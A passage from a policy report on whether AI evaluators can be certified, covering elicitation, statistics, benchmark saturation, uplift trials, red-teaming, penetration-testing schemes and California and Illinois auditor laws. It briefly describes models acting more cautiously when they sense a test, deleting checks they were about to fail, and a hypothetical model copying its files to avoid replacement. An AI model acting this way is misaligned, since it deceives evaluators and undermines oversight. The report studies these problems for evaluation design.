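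Together, the exercises suggest that evaluators cannot yet predict which details will affect scores. In 2024 the wording of the instructions moved a score by up to nine points, while in 2025 it had little effect. These findings do not conflict, because the models, tasks and instructions were all different, but an examiner cannot draw a general rule from either.

The exercises also test the procedure less thoroughly than the list of participants implies. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each of the ten member institutes did in the three published exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff wrote fraud tasks and translated test material for the third exercise, but there is no record of them running a model. Joint authorship of a report therefore does not show that ten teams would get the same result.

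### Proving that an ability is absent

For a mathematics problem, the answer key is the reference standard. Many safety claims are harder to check. A developer who says that a model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon is claiming that the model lacks an ability, and evaluators have no reference standard for checking that claim comparable to the angiogram in cardiology.

Success proves that a model has the ability being tested, but the model may fail only because the evaluator elicited that ability poorly, for example by giving poor instructions, supplying the wrong tools or stopping too early.

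Statistics can deal with only part of this. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 100 independent attempts. The usual calculation puts its true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but only for those instructions, tools and limits. Even a 3% success rate could be too risky, because someone with the same set-up would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Elicitation methods are still unsettled, including when to stop. In the hacking exercise, doubling the text a model could read and write from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short chunks of text) produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to stop early, and the other often repeated itself until it reached the limit. However, *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites UK work on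 similar tasks in which success rates rose with higher token limits. Candidates examined on the first result alone would have learned to stop too soon.

The nearest thing to a reference standard for misuse is probably a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only ordinary resources such as internet search. These studies are slow, and those on weapons have to use harmless substitute tasks. A null result applies only to the people who took part and the model they used.

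When a test has no simple answer key, evaluators often use a second model as a judge and compare its marks with human ones. Seah and colleagues did this in their tests of fraud and leaks of private data. The human annotators could see the judge models' verdicts while they worked, which may have biased their own marks towards those verdicts.

AI evaluation probably has its own verification bias. An alarming score leads to further testing, but a model with a reassuring score may be released without any. Missed abilities would then go uncounted for the same reason as missed heart disease.

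Some models also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. A model may act more cautiously in an evaluation than it would with a customer, whereas knowing that a cardiologist is looking does not widen a patient's arteries. In its guidance, the network tells evaluators to report any case where a model writes that it may be in a test. It also warns that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and says that measuring this unstated awareness is still an open research problem. Models can also score higher than their ability warrants by finding the answers online or deleting a check that they were about to fail.

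For these reasons, AI evaluation has no figures comparable to the 85% and 75% in the stress-test example. To calculate a test's sensitivity for a dangerous ability, researchers would need to run it on models already known to have that ability and count how many it detected. They could create such models by training them to hide a known skill, but deliberately hidden skills may be easier or harder to find than unsuspected ones. Until reliable figures exist, an evaluator cannot turn a low score into a probability that the model is safe.

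### A benchmark that lasted fourteen months

Stress tests change slowly enough for a physician to use the same method for most of a career, but AI benchmarks can stop being useful within a couple of years. One example is Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the best models. This took about 14 months, while a certificate in nuclear cardiology lasts ten years.

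When a benchmark becomes saturated, its problems still have correct answers and knowing how to recognise saturation is still useful, but knowledge of which test to use and what counts as a high score goes out of date. An examination about particular benchmarks would need new questions every few months, whereas one about how to choose and check a benchmark could last much longer.

NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard for AI testing limited the standard to definitions and a general framework, without detailed technical requirements, because the field was moving too fast. NIST's definition of testing requires a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, which would exclude much current red-teaming.

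### What evaluators already agree on

The existing agreement mostly covers how to run a test properly. Parts of the network's guidance are specific enough to show what a candidate would have to know.

Its clearest rule is that evaluators should not tune on the questions that will produce the final score. Tuning means trying different instructions and settings, which an evaluator has to do to get a model's best performance. The guidance suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the full set, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the end. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, so an examiner could fail a candidate for tuning on the final questions but not for keeping back 40%.

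The guidance recommends running each question several times and reporting the uncertainty of the result. Repeated runs are needed because the same model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, as happened with about half of the puzzles in the easier collection of the hacking exercise. Practice has been slower to change. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

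Evaluators also broadly agree about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training and so scores higher than it should. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. In July 2026, NIST began a voluntary programme in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on data the developers have never had, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme started with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and NIST warned against assuming that early scores would predict performance elsewhere.

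Record-keeping is the least controversial area. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings. They should also read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and compare any automated judge's scores with human scores on a sample. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise could explain their different scores only because they had kept such records.

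It is nearly settled that evaluators should report the purpose of the test, the method and its limits. The main exception is sensitive detail, such as questions about pathogens or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian paper that argues for openness about methods but for withholding such details.

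The guidance covers only automated tests that someone else has built. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The network plans to cover agents next.

### What an examiner could mark today

An examiner could already write a respectable exam for AI evaluators on running automated tests. The table gives examples of questions that have a right answer, alongside related ones that do not yet have one.

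| Subject | An examiner could mark this | Experts could reasonably disagree about this |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistics** | A model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Roughly how uncertain is that score? | How many failed attempts are enough to call an ability absent? |
| **Elicitation** | An evaluator tuned the instructions on the final questions. What is wrong with the score? | Has this evaluator brought out the model's full ability? |
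| **Contamination** | The training data included the test questions. Which way will the score err? | Does a high score on this private test show a general ability? |
| **Logs** | Why did this run fail, when the log shows a missing file? | Did the model recognise the test without writing so? |
| **Reporting** | Which settings must the report include? | Does this result justify releasing the model? |

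The left-hand questions are worth asking. Experienced government teams have made these kinds of mistakes, and a candidate who could find the fault in a log would show a skill that improves results. The answers in some subjects, especially statistics, would also stay correct throughout a long certification period.

Most of the questions in the right-hand column are about what a result means. Interpretation carries more marks than any other part of the nuclear cardiology examination, and an examiner of AI evaluators would have the fewest agreed answers for it. A certificate based on the left-hand column could show that its holder knows how to run and document an automated test, but not yet that the holder can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

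## Dividing AI evaluation into methods that could be certified

An examination on running automated tests would cover only part of what evaluators do. People who run laboratory trials or try to get past a model's safeguards need different skills and make different mistakes. Echocardiography suits a separate certificate because it has its own skills and typical errors, and a steady supply of cases for trainees to learn from. AI evaluation may also include methods that meet these conditions, but the boundaries between them are not obvious.

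AI evaluation also divides by subject, which complicates certification by method. Echocardiograms all examine the heart, but benchmarks can cover subjects as different as chemistry and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls for assessors to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, for example by using a biologist to assess biological weapons risks. A certificate in one method would therefore cover only part of the expertise a test needs, and a subject specialist would have to supply the rest.

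One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents and existing generative models are "80% non-overlapping". That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that skill in one method may not carry over to another.

### Benchmarks and long agent tasks

An evaluator who runs an automated benchmark chooses a set of questions, writes the instructions, runs the model repeatedly and scores the answers with software. A serious error is to mistake a quirk of the test for a fact about the model. For example, the Frontier Model Forum asks whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises measure the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles.

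This is the easiest method to certify now. An examiner could give every candidate the same archived test runs, some with planted faults, and grade them on whether they find the faults.

In a long agent task, the evaluator builds a computer environment and gives the model tools and a job that would take a skilled person hours or days. Suppose the job is to repair a large program, and the evaluator has accidentally left a working copy in a folder. If the model copies it, an evaluator who checks only that the program works will report an ability that the model has not shown.

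An examiner could test for this by giving candidates a faulty environment and several long transcripts and asking which results should count. Experts could still disagree about how much time and money to allow a model before recording a failure, or how to score a nearly finished job. Agent tasks use the same statistics and record-keeping as benchmarks, so they might work best as an addition to a benchmark certificate, much as the echocardiography board recognises stress studies as an additional skill.

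### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials of how much AI helps people do a task have a stronger claim to be a separate method, because the evaluator has to test people as well as a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute.

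Much of the evaluator's skill lay in preventing bias. The two groups worked in separate spaces and submitted samples under code names. Two coordinators who had no part in the scoring collected the samples, and staff mixed them before testing so that the scorers could not tell which group each came from. The researchers registered their main outcome before participants started. They also had to improvise on the second day, when they introduced a lower mark for moving on to the next tasks because early success rates on the opening test, measuring liquids, were so low.

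Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Reporting that AI does not help would be a serious error, because with so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

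Their other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later added an analysis combining the tasks, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

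Elicitation is a problem here too, but the participants do the prompting. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with more practice might have got more help from the same models, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

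An examiner could test candidates on most of this method today, because researchers in medicine and other fields have long agreed on how to randomise participants, blind the scorers and choose a sample size. But experts have not agreed on how large an improvement would be dangerous, or on how well success with a harmless virus predicts success with a dangerous one.

### Testing safeguards and goals

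In adversarial testing of safeguards, a red-teamer agrees with the developer on what would count as a breach, tries to cause one, and records each attempt so that someone else can repeat it. It is a serious error to call an answer dangerous because it sounds dangerous, when it is wrong or gives no more help than a textbook. An examiner could grade the red-teamer's records, judgement of severity, and ability to find weaknesses the examiner already knows about. There is no agreed way to measure how much of the range of possible attacks a red-teamer has covered.

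Evaluators who test a model's goals and honesty invent situations where it could gain something by deceiving or disobeying people, then see what it does. For example, a model working for an imaginary company might read that a newer model will replace it, then copy its own files to another server. It may be trying to avoid replacement, but it may also be following an earlier instruction to protect its work, or acting out a scene that resembles fiction. The serious error is to settle on one explanation without testing the others. An examiner could ask how a candidate would vary the situation to distinguish between the explanations, but often could not say which was correct.

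### What CHECK examines

Adversarial testing has a close precedent in penetration testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test the security of government systems and critical infrastructure by trying to break in. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes the work as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Testers cannot rely on a fixed procedure because real attackers do not follow one.

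CHECK combines accreditation of firms with certification of people. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) allows only people registered by the NCSC on a test team. Team leaders need at least a "Principal" title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, and team members need a "Practitioner" title. Both need security clearance.

The link to professional registration is recent. The Cyber Scheme, one of the examining bodies, says in *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* that team leaders had until the end of March 2025 to obtain their titles and team members had until the end of March 2026. Anyone who missed the deadline had to stop working under CHECK until they obtained a title.

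The examinations are practical. The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Infrastructure Exam* costs £1,600 plus VAT. The examiner plays a client, and the candidate has up to ten minutes to ask what the test should cover. The candidate then spends four and a half hours attacking a practice network, draws a map of it and explains the main findings in an interview. The *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Web Application* exam follows the same pattern for websites. The marking sheet for the junior exam, *CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)*, also has pass-or-fail entries for report writing, business risk, and law and ethics.

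The two specialisms, networks and web applications, work much like modalities in cardiology. Whoever leads a test must hold the qualification for that kind of system. CREST, another examining body, says in *NCSC (CHECK)* that someone who wants to lead both kinds of test must pass in both. Testers must also pass a recognised examination and complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, although the Council was still working out how to check the hours.

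The specialisms have changed with the technology. NCSC's older *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines* based its practical "Assault courses" on subjects such as Unix, Windows NT and firewalls, and mentioned web weaknesses only as a possible later addition. A scheme for AI evaluators could likewise start with one or two methods and add others as they mature.

### Certifying work without a fixed procedure

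CHECK's examiners can mark open-ended work, even though candidates may take different routes through the practice system, because they set up the system themselves and know which weaknesses it contains.

For real tests, the NCSC mostly regulates the beginning and the end. The firm has to agree the scope with the client, cover a minimum set of steps, and test for all obvious weaknesses within that scope. In the report, it has to rate each weakness and propose a remedy. In between, the tester has a good deal of freedom, but relying heavily on automated scanners without interpreting their results falls short of the standard. The NCSC based its definitions of the minimum steps on text from an AI language model, which suggests that the steps are fairly uncontroversial.

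Firms must also send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and it examines random samples throughout the year, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). Reviewing these reports gives stronger evidence of practical skill than the supervisors' letters that the cardiology boards rely on. A report can reveal careless testing or poor reasoning, but it is unlikely to show which weaknesses the team missed.

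The same guide tells buyers that the NCSC has not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as the systems that run industrial equipment. Buyers have to verify firms' claims to this expertise themselves. AI models would probably raise the same difficulty, because a person can be very good at breaking into networks without knowing how to test a model's safeguards.

CHECK gets its force mainly from government purchasing. *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, government guidance from 2022, tells central government organisations to choose a CHECK member but lets other public bodies use testers from several other schemes. *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, from the housing ministry (MHCLG), sends external tests through CHECK but lets the ministry's own security staff run tests internally if its technical authority agrees. Private companies can hire any tester they like,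 so the credential is much weaker than a licence.

Some practitioners have doubted whether CHECK certification means much. *Unauthorised Access*, an older handbook for penetration testers, claims that departments used whichever firms they liked and that the hardest part of joining CHECK was paying the fee. The current examinations make the complaint about the fee less convincing. However, there seems to be no published study of whether CHECK teams find more weaknesses than other testers, so CHECK is stronger evidence that testers can be certified than that certification improves testing.

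A certificate in AI red-teaming could copy much of the design of penetration-testing certificates. Examiners could use a retired model whose weaknesses they know, or a small model with a weakness they have trained into it. Marking would be harder than in penetration testing, because when a red-teamer gets a worrying answer from a model, a chemist may be needed to judge whether it would help anyone cause harm. Three years between examinations may also be too long if knowing the weaknesses of one generation of models does little to help candidates find those of the next.

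The security industry has started to extend its credentials to AI testing. CREST has a new accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems, including the data sources and tools connected to a model, SecurityBrief US reported in August 2026. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told IoT Insider that offering such tests is different from showing the ability to do them well. The accreditation belongs to the firm, so an evaluator who leaves cannot take it to the next employer.

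### The certificates already on sale

Individuals can already buy several AI credentials, but few require the holder to carry out an evaluation. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* is the closest to CHECK's examinations. Candidates have 24 hours to work through questions and practical challenges on attacking and defending language models. One attempt costs $299, and a package of two attempts and a recorded course costs $1,199. The certification does not require a period of supervised work.

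The practical format is a strength. Learn Prompting claims only that certificate holders can show they passed its assessment. On the certificate's page, it gives no pass rate and no evidence that those who pass find more faults than those who fail. The company also sells the course that prepares people for the exam. This is common among training firms, but it gives the company a reason to keep candidates happy. An independent board would face less of that pressure.

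*CT-AI Version 2.0*, a syllabus from the international software testing qualifications board ISTQB, describes a certificate for software testers who work on AI systems. It includes red-teaming, exploratory testing and hands-on exercises on measuring a model's performance. It also covers the difficulty of defining a correct answer, a problem that a candidate can learn to explain without being able to solve it for a client. The recommended training has fallen from four days to three, whereas nuclear cardiology candidates train for months.

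ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, offers its Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and auditing more than running capability tests. ISACA also planned an AI risk certificate for the second quarter of 2026, and recruited volunteers to try it at a discount and give feedback before the launch. Their feedback may improve the questions, but it cannot show whether certified people assess risk more accurately.

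Other issuers concentrate on audit and governance. ForHumanity and BABL AI run their own programmes to train and certify AI auditors, according to Groves and colleagues. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers an AI governance course and a related certificate, and the International Association for Algorithm Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. These credentials may well suit people who check a company's records and procedures, but they are less relevant to a hospital or government department that wants to know who can run a trial like Hong's.

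None of these issuers appears to have published a study comparing evaluations by certified and uncertified people. The cardiology boards have little evidence of this kind either, but they at least require long supervised training.

### The case for separate tracks

In an interview study published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology in July 2025, Groves and colleagues argue that one general certificate would not fit such varied work. The interviewees named technical, legal and risk-management skills as essential, but doubted that anyone would be expert in all of them and preferred teams of specialists. One interviewee suggested separate tracks for technical testing, risk management and legal questions.

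The study compares this with privacy work, where people often start with a general certificate and add one for a particular field, such as health care. The comparison supports modular certification, but not necessarily a certificate for each method of evaluation. All five methods above would fit within the single track for technical testing. The case for dividing them further depends on how much their errors differ.

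Groves and colleagues also warn that a certificate may come to signal inexperience. People with an established reputation have little reason to take an exam, and one interviewee said that many of those already doing the work "don't need another certification". If only newcomers apply, buyers may reasonably infer that someone with a certificate has little experience.

An AI board could give its certificate a better start by letting established practitioners qualify on experience at first, as the nuclear cardiology board did, or by asking respected evaluators to take the first examination. But if the board admitted its best-known certificate holders without examining them, people could learn little about the examination from their success.

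Another concern in the study is that a certificate broad enough to stay current may not mean much. A general certificate could also make its holder overconfident in an unfamiliar field such as finance or medicine. These warnings are sensible, but they come from only 15 people, some of whom had a stake in certification. Many suggested that their own organisation was best placed to run it.

### An illustration: a certificate in human-assistance trials

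Trials that measure how much AI helps people are probably the best place to try a certificate in a single method, apart from automated benchmarks. The design below is an illustration that no board offers, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Part | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| **Prerequisites** | Two years of research with human participants, and training in statistics and research ethics |
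| **Supervised cases** | Substantial work on two trials, and written critiques of ten finished ones |
| **Written examination** | Three hours on randomisation, blinding, sample size, missing data and interpretation |
| **Practical examination** | One day to repair a flawed trial plan, analyse data from a simulated trial and report the result |
| **Exclusions** | Laboratory safety, choosing substitutes for weapons tasks, decisions about releasing a model, and all other evaluation methods |
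| **Renewal** | Every three years, with recent work on a trial and a short test on current AI systems |

Supervised cases would be the hardest part to arrange. A nuclear cardiology trainee can interpret 300 scans, but Hong's trial occupied a laboratory for eight weeks and produced one result. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and most had ten or fewer participants, so candidates would have to learn partly from AI trials in other fields, such as education and software development, that use the same basic design.

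The written examination could include questions with definite answers, such as how many people a trial needs. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong's trial, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, they need about 315 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong had. A candidate who recommends 75 per group has made a mistake that could lead a developer to dismiss a real danger.

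For the practical examination, the board could plant faults in the simulated data, such as members of the group without AI secretly using it, or scorers learning who was in which group. In Hong's trial, four people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. A good candidate would run that check without being asked and report it.

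The exclusions matter because a buyer could easily expect too much of the certificate. Someone who can run a fair trial may not know whether growing harmless cells is a good substitute for a step in making a weapon. The team would need a biologist to judge that, and the certificate should not imply otherwise. The renewal rule uses CHECK's three-year cycle because the statistics will hardly change in that time, but the models and people's experience with AI will.

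To test its certificate, a board could ask certified and uncertified researchers to plan the same trial, remove the names from the plans, and have experienced reviewers count the serious faults. Cost may be a bigger obstacle than design, because few people run these trials. A similar shortage of likely candidates discouraged the American Board of Internal Medicine from certifying critical care ultrasound. A module within a broader certificate might be more realistic.

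### Why the same design fails for a model's goals

A board would have trouble even setting prerequisites if it used the same design for people who test whether a model is honest or has goals its developers did not intend. Experimental psychology, machine learning and security research all seem relevant, but nobody knows which best prepares a person for this work.

The supervised cases are a more serious problem. A trainee who concludes that a model copied its files to avoid replacement has nothing like an angiogram to check her answer against. Her supervisor may prefer another explanation, but that is only a second opinion. After 300 such cases, she might agree with her supervisor more often without being more accurate.

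The written examination could cover controls, sample sizes and records. A question about whether a particular transcript shows deception would not have one correct answer, because experts may disagree about what counts as intending to deceive. In a human-assistance trial, randomisation helps establish whether AI caused a difference in participants' success. Repeating a test of a model's goals with different instructions can show what affects its behaviour, but several explanations may still fit the results.

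For the practical examination, developers could train models to have a hidden goal and ask candidates to find it. The examiners would know the answer, as they do in CHECK. This is probably the most promising approach, and it would be useful for training evaluators even without a certificate. But as with deliberately hidden skills, a candidate who finds a planted goal may still miss one that developed by accident.

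Publishing the syllabus could also make evaluations of AI models less reliable. A board normally tells candidates what it will examine and releases sample questions. If that material enters the training data of later models, those models may get better at recognising the situations that certified evaluators use to test them. The board could keep its examples secret, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the examination was any good.

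The certificate would therefore have to exclude most of what a client wants to know. An accurate one might state that the holder can design and properly document a controlled test of a model's behaviour, but that nobody has verified the holder's ability to identify the model's goals. A client about to release a model would still have to decide how much to trust the evaluator's interpretation.

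## Present rules on who may evaluate AI systems

Before 2028, the law will do little to help clients judge whether an evaluator is competent. By December 2026, California, Illinois and Virginia had passed laws about outside auditors or verifiers of AI, but most of the requirements had not yet taken effect. None of these laws requires individuals to pass an examination or limits auditors to particular methods.

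The state laws mostly cover an auditor's identity and conduct or a firm's competence, while the UK government plans to begin with the competence of individuals. Routine inspection of finished AI audits is still only a proposal.

### California's compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, California will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without first registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law became Chapter 178 of 2026 on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which has the enacted text. Under earlier versions of the bill, the requirement would have started in 2027.

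An audit is "covered" only if its purpose is to assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Suppose a large developer has promised in its published safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. California already requires such developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An outside firm that checks whether the developer has a working procedure for those tests is conducting a covered audit. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues probably isn't covered, because it measures what a model can do for people, not the developer's controls.

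It is less clear whether red-teamers must register. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens could count as a system that the developer needs for compliance, and a red-teamer hired to get past it is arguably assessing that system. The Act allows the agency to write regulations, so the agency could settle the question before 2029. Until then, a cautious red-teaming firm with Californian clients might register anyway.

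The wording is also unclear about developers' own staff. The Act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which seems to exclude internal teams. But the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, and the definition of a covered audit doesn't mention third parties. Read literally, the ban could cover internal compliance reviews, which could never meet the Act's independence rules, though legislators presumably did not intend this.

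Registration requires no proof of skill. The auditor pays an annual fee and files:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

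An auditor could list a private certificate already on sale, but it could also register without one. Auditors must explain publicly why their methods should be trusted, which is the most useful requirement for a buyer. They can redact trade secrets, however, and the Act does not require the agency to judge whether the explanation is sound. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

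Covered audits will be illegal without this credential, so it has the force of a licence within its small area. That is unusual for a credential whose applicants have to show no more competence than the Ohio cardiologist did to get her billing number.

The Act also sets requirements for auditors after they register. Each audit team must together have the knowledge and skills the audit requires, including any specialist expertise. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification that could greatly weaken the requirement because the field has so few standards. Their report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

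The rules also cover independence. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a substantial role in the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that restriction. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore give it a favorable audit and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

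The agency will probably hear about incompetence mainly through complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Under federal rules on radioactive tracers, by contrast, a physician has to show her training before she can become an authorised user.

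### What accountants are excused from

Accountants must also register, but a licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the Act's independence rules. It also satisfies the rules on the report's contents, as long as the report addresses the required subjects. The independence rules include the requirement to have a competent team, so for accountants the general duty of competence in their professional code replaces that requirement.

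Complaints against accountants are also handled differently. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. This spares accountants from conflicting rules under two regulators, and they have long experience of checking companies' controls. However, an accountancy licence is no evidence that the holder can tell when a score is low only because of poor elicitation. A developer may find it easier to defend in public the choice of an accounting firm over a small technical evaluator, even for an audit that depends on technical judgement.

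### How California will choose verification organisations

SB 813, which became law on the same day, deals with competence more directly. It creates the designation "independent verification organisation" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the measurements behind those assessments. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

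The bill changed so much that older summaries of it are misleading. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes through the official digests. At first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong financial reason to seek certification, much as Medicare's payment rule gives imaging practices a reason to seek accreditation.

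By the summer of 2026, the bill had replaced the presumption with a state commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two kinds of standard, one for minimum compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. Verification organisations would have been "effectively super-auditors" who could apply the advanced standard. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. Fathom, the policy group whose interviews found that buyers have trouble judging evaluators, sponsored the bill and so has an interest in that finding.

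The enacted version has neither the commission nor the two standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements. Applicants will submit their qualifications, supporting documents, and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

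- can assess the risks of a system in operation and identify the measurements behind the assessment
- employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses

A verification organisation may charge a developer market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

How strict this will be depends on what the agency counts as enough expertise. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These people know the technology, but the companies' engineers would help set the standard for outsiders who may later assess their employers. Under the Act, applicants also propose their own methods, which is sensible while methods are unsettled. But state officials must then judge whether an unfamiliar test is sound, without the written protocols that an accreditor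 of heart laboratories can rely on.

The Act does not divide the designation by method, so an organisation that excels at finding software vulnerabilities could receive the same title as one that runs human-assistance trials. When the agency writes the criteria, it could ask applicants to name a specialty, which would help buyers.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misleading statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A designated organisation will report each year on its methods, governance and funding. An earlier version would also have required it to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safety measures were adequate, which would have given legislators more information about the field.

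SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the Act will be relevant but not conclusive. Developers might still pay for an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but they have much less incentive to do so than under the original bill.

### Illinois requires the audit

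California will have a list of auditors but will not require anyone to hire them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, though the state has no list of auditors. These developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

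The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The Act's only explanation is that this includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This is an odd test, because a large consultancy that has hired such people might pass it easily, while a new firm founded by leading experts may have little experience of employing anyone. The audit provision sets no examination, names no body to approve auditors in advance, and lets the developer choose the auditor.

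Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents published only in part. The developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no notes. These restrictions can protect real secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later that the evidence supported a conclusion.

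The report must list everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods. The lead auditor must sign it, which puts that person's reputation at stake. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. This is the audits' main limit, because if a developer's framework promises a weak test for biological risk and the developer runs it, an auditor could find full compliance even though a good evaluator would consider the test useless. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal some weaknesses, but the Act does not require the auditor to test the model.

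Other outsiders may run those tests. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when it releases a model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The Illinois Act sets no qualifications for these evaluators, including red-teamers, though it requires competence from the person who checks the paperwork describing their findings.

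Finding enough auditors may be difficult because no established group of firms does this work every year. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that does not exist, which is a little too strong because METR has already reviewed a risk report from Anthropic. The Act may help create such a group by guaranteeing work from some of the richest companies in the industry. It could also change before it takes effect. The day after the governor signed it, Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists planned to seek amendments.

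California's law will probably affect audits done under Illinois law. An audit of compliance with Illinois law alone should not need Californian registration, because the Californian Act appears to cover only compliance with California's own laws. But both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company would want one audit to cover both. From 2029, that audit would need an auditor registered in California. A Californian designation might also become the easiest way for auditors to show Illinois officials that they are competent.

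### Virginia studies a licence

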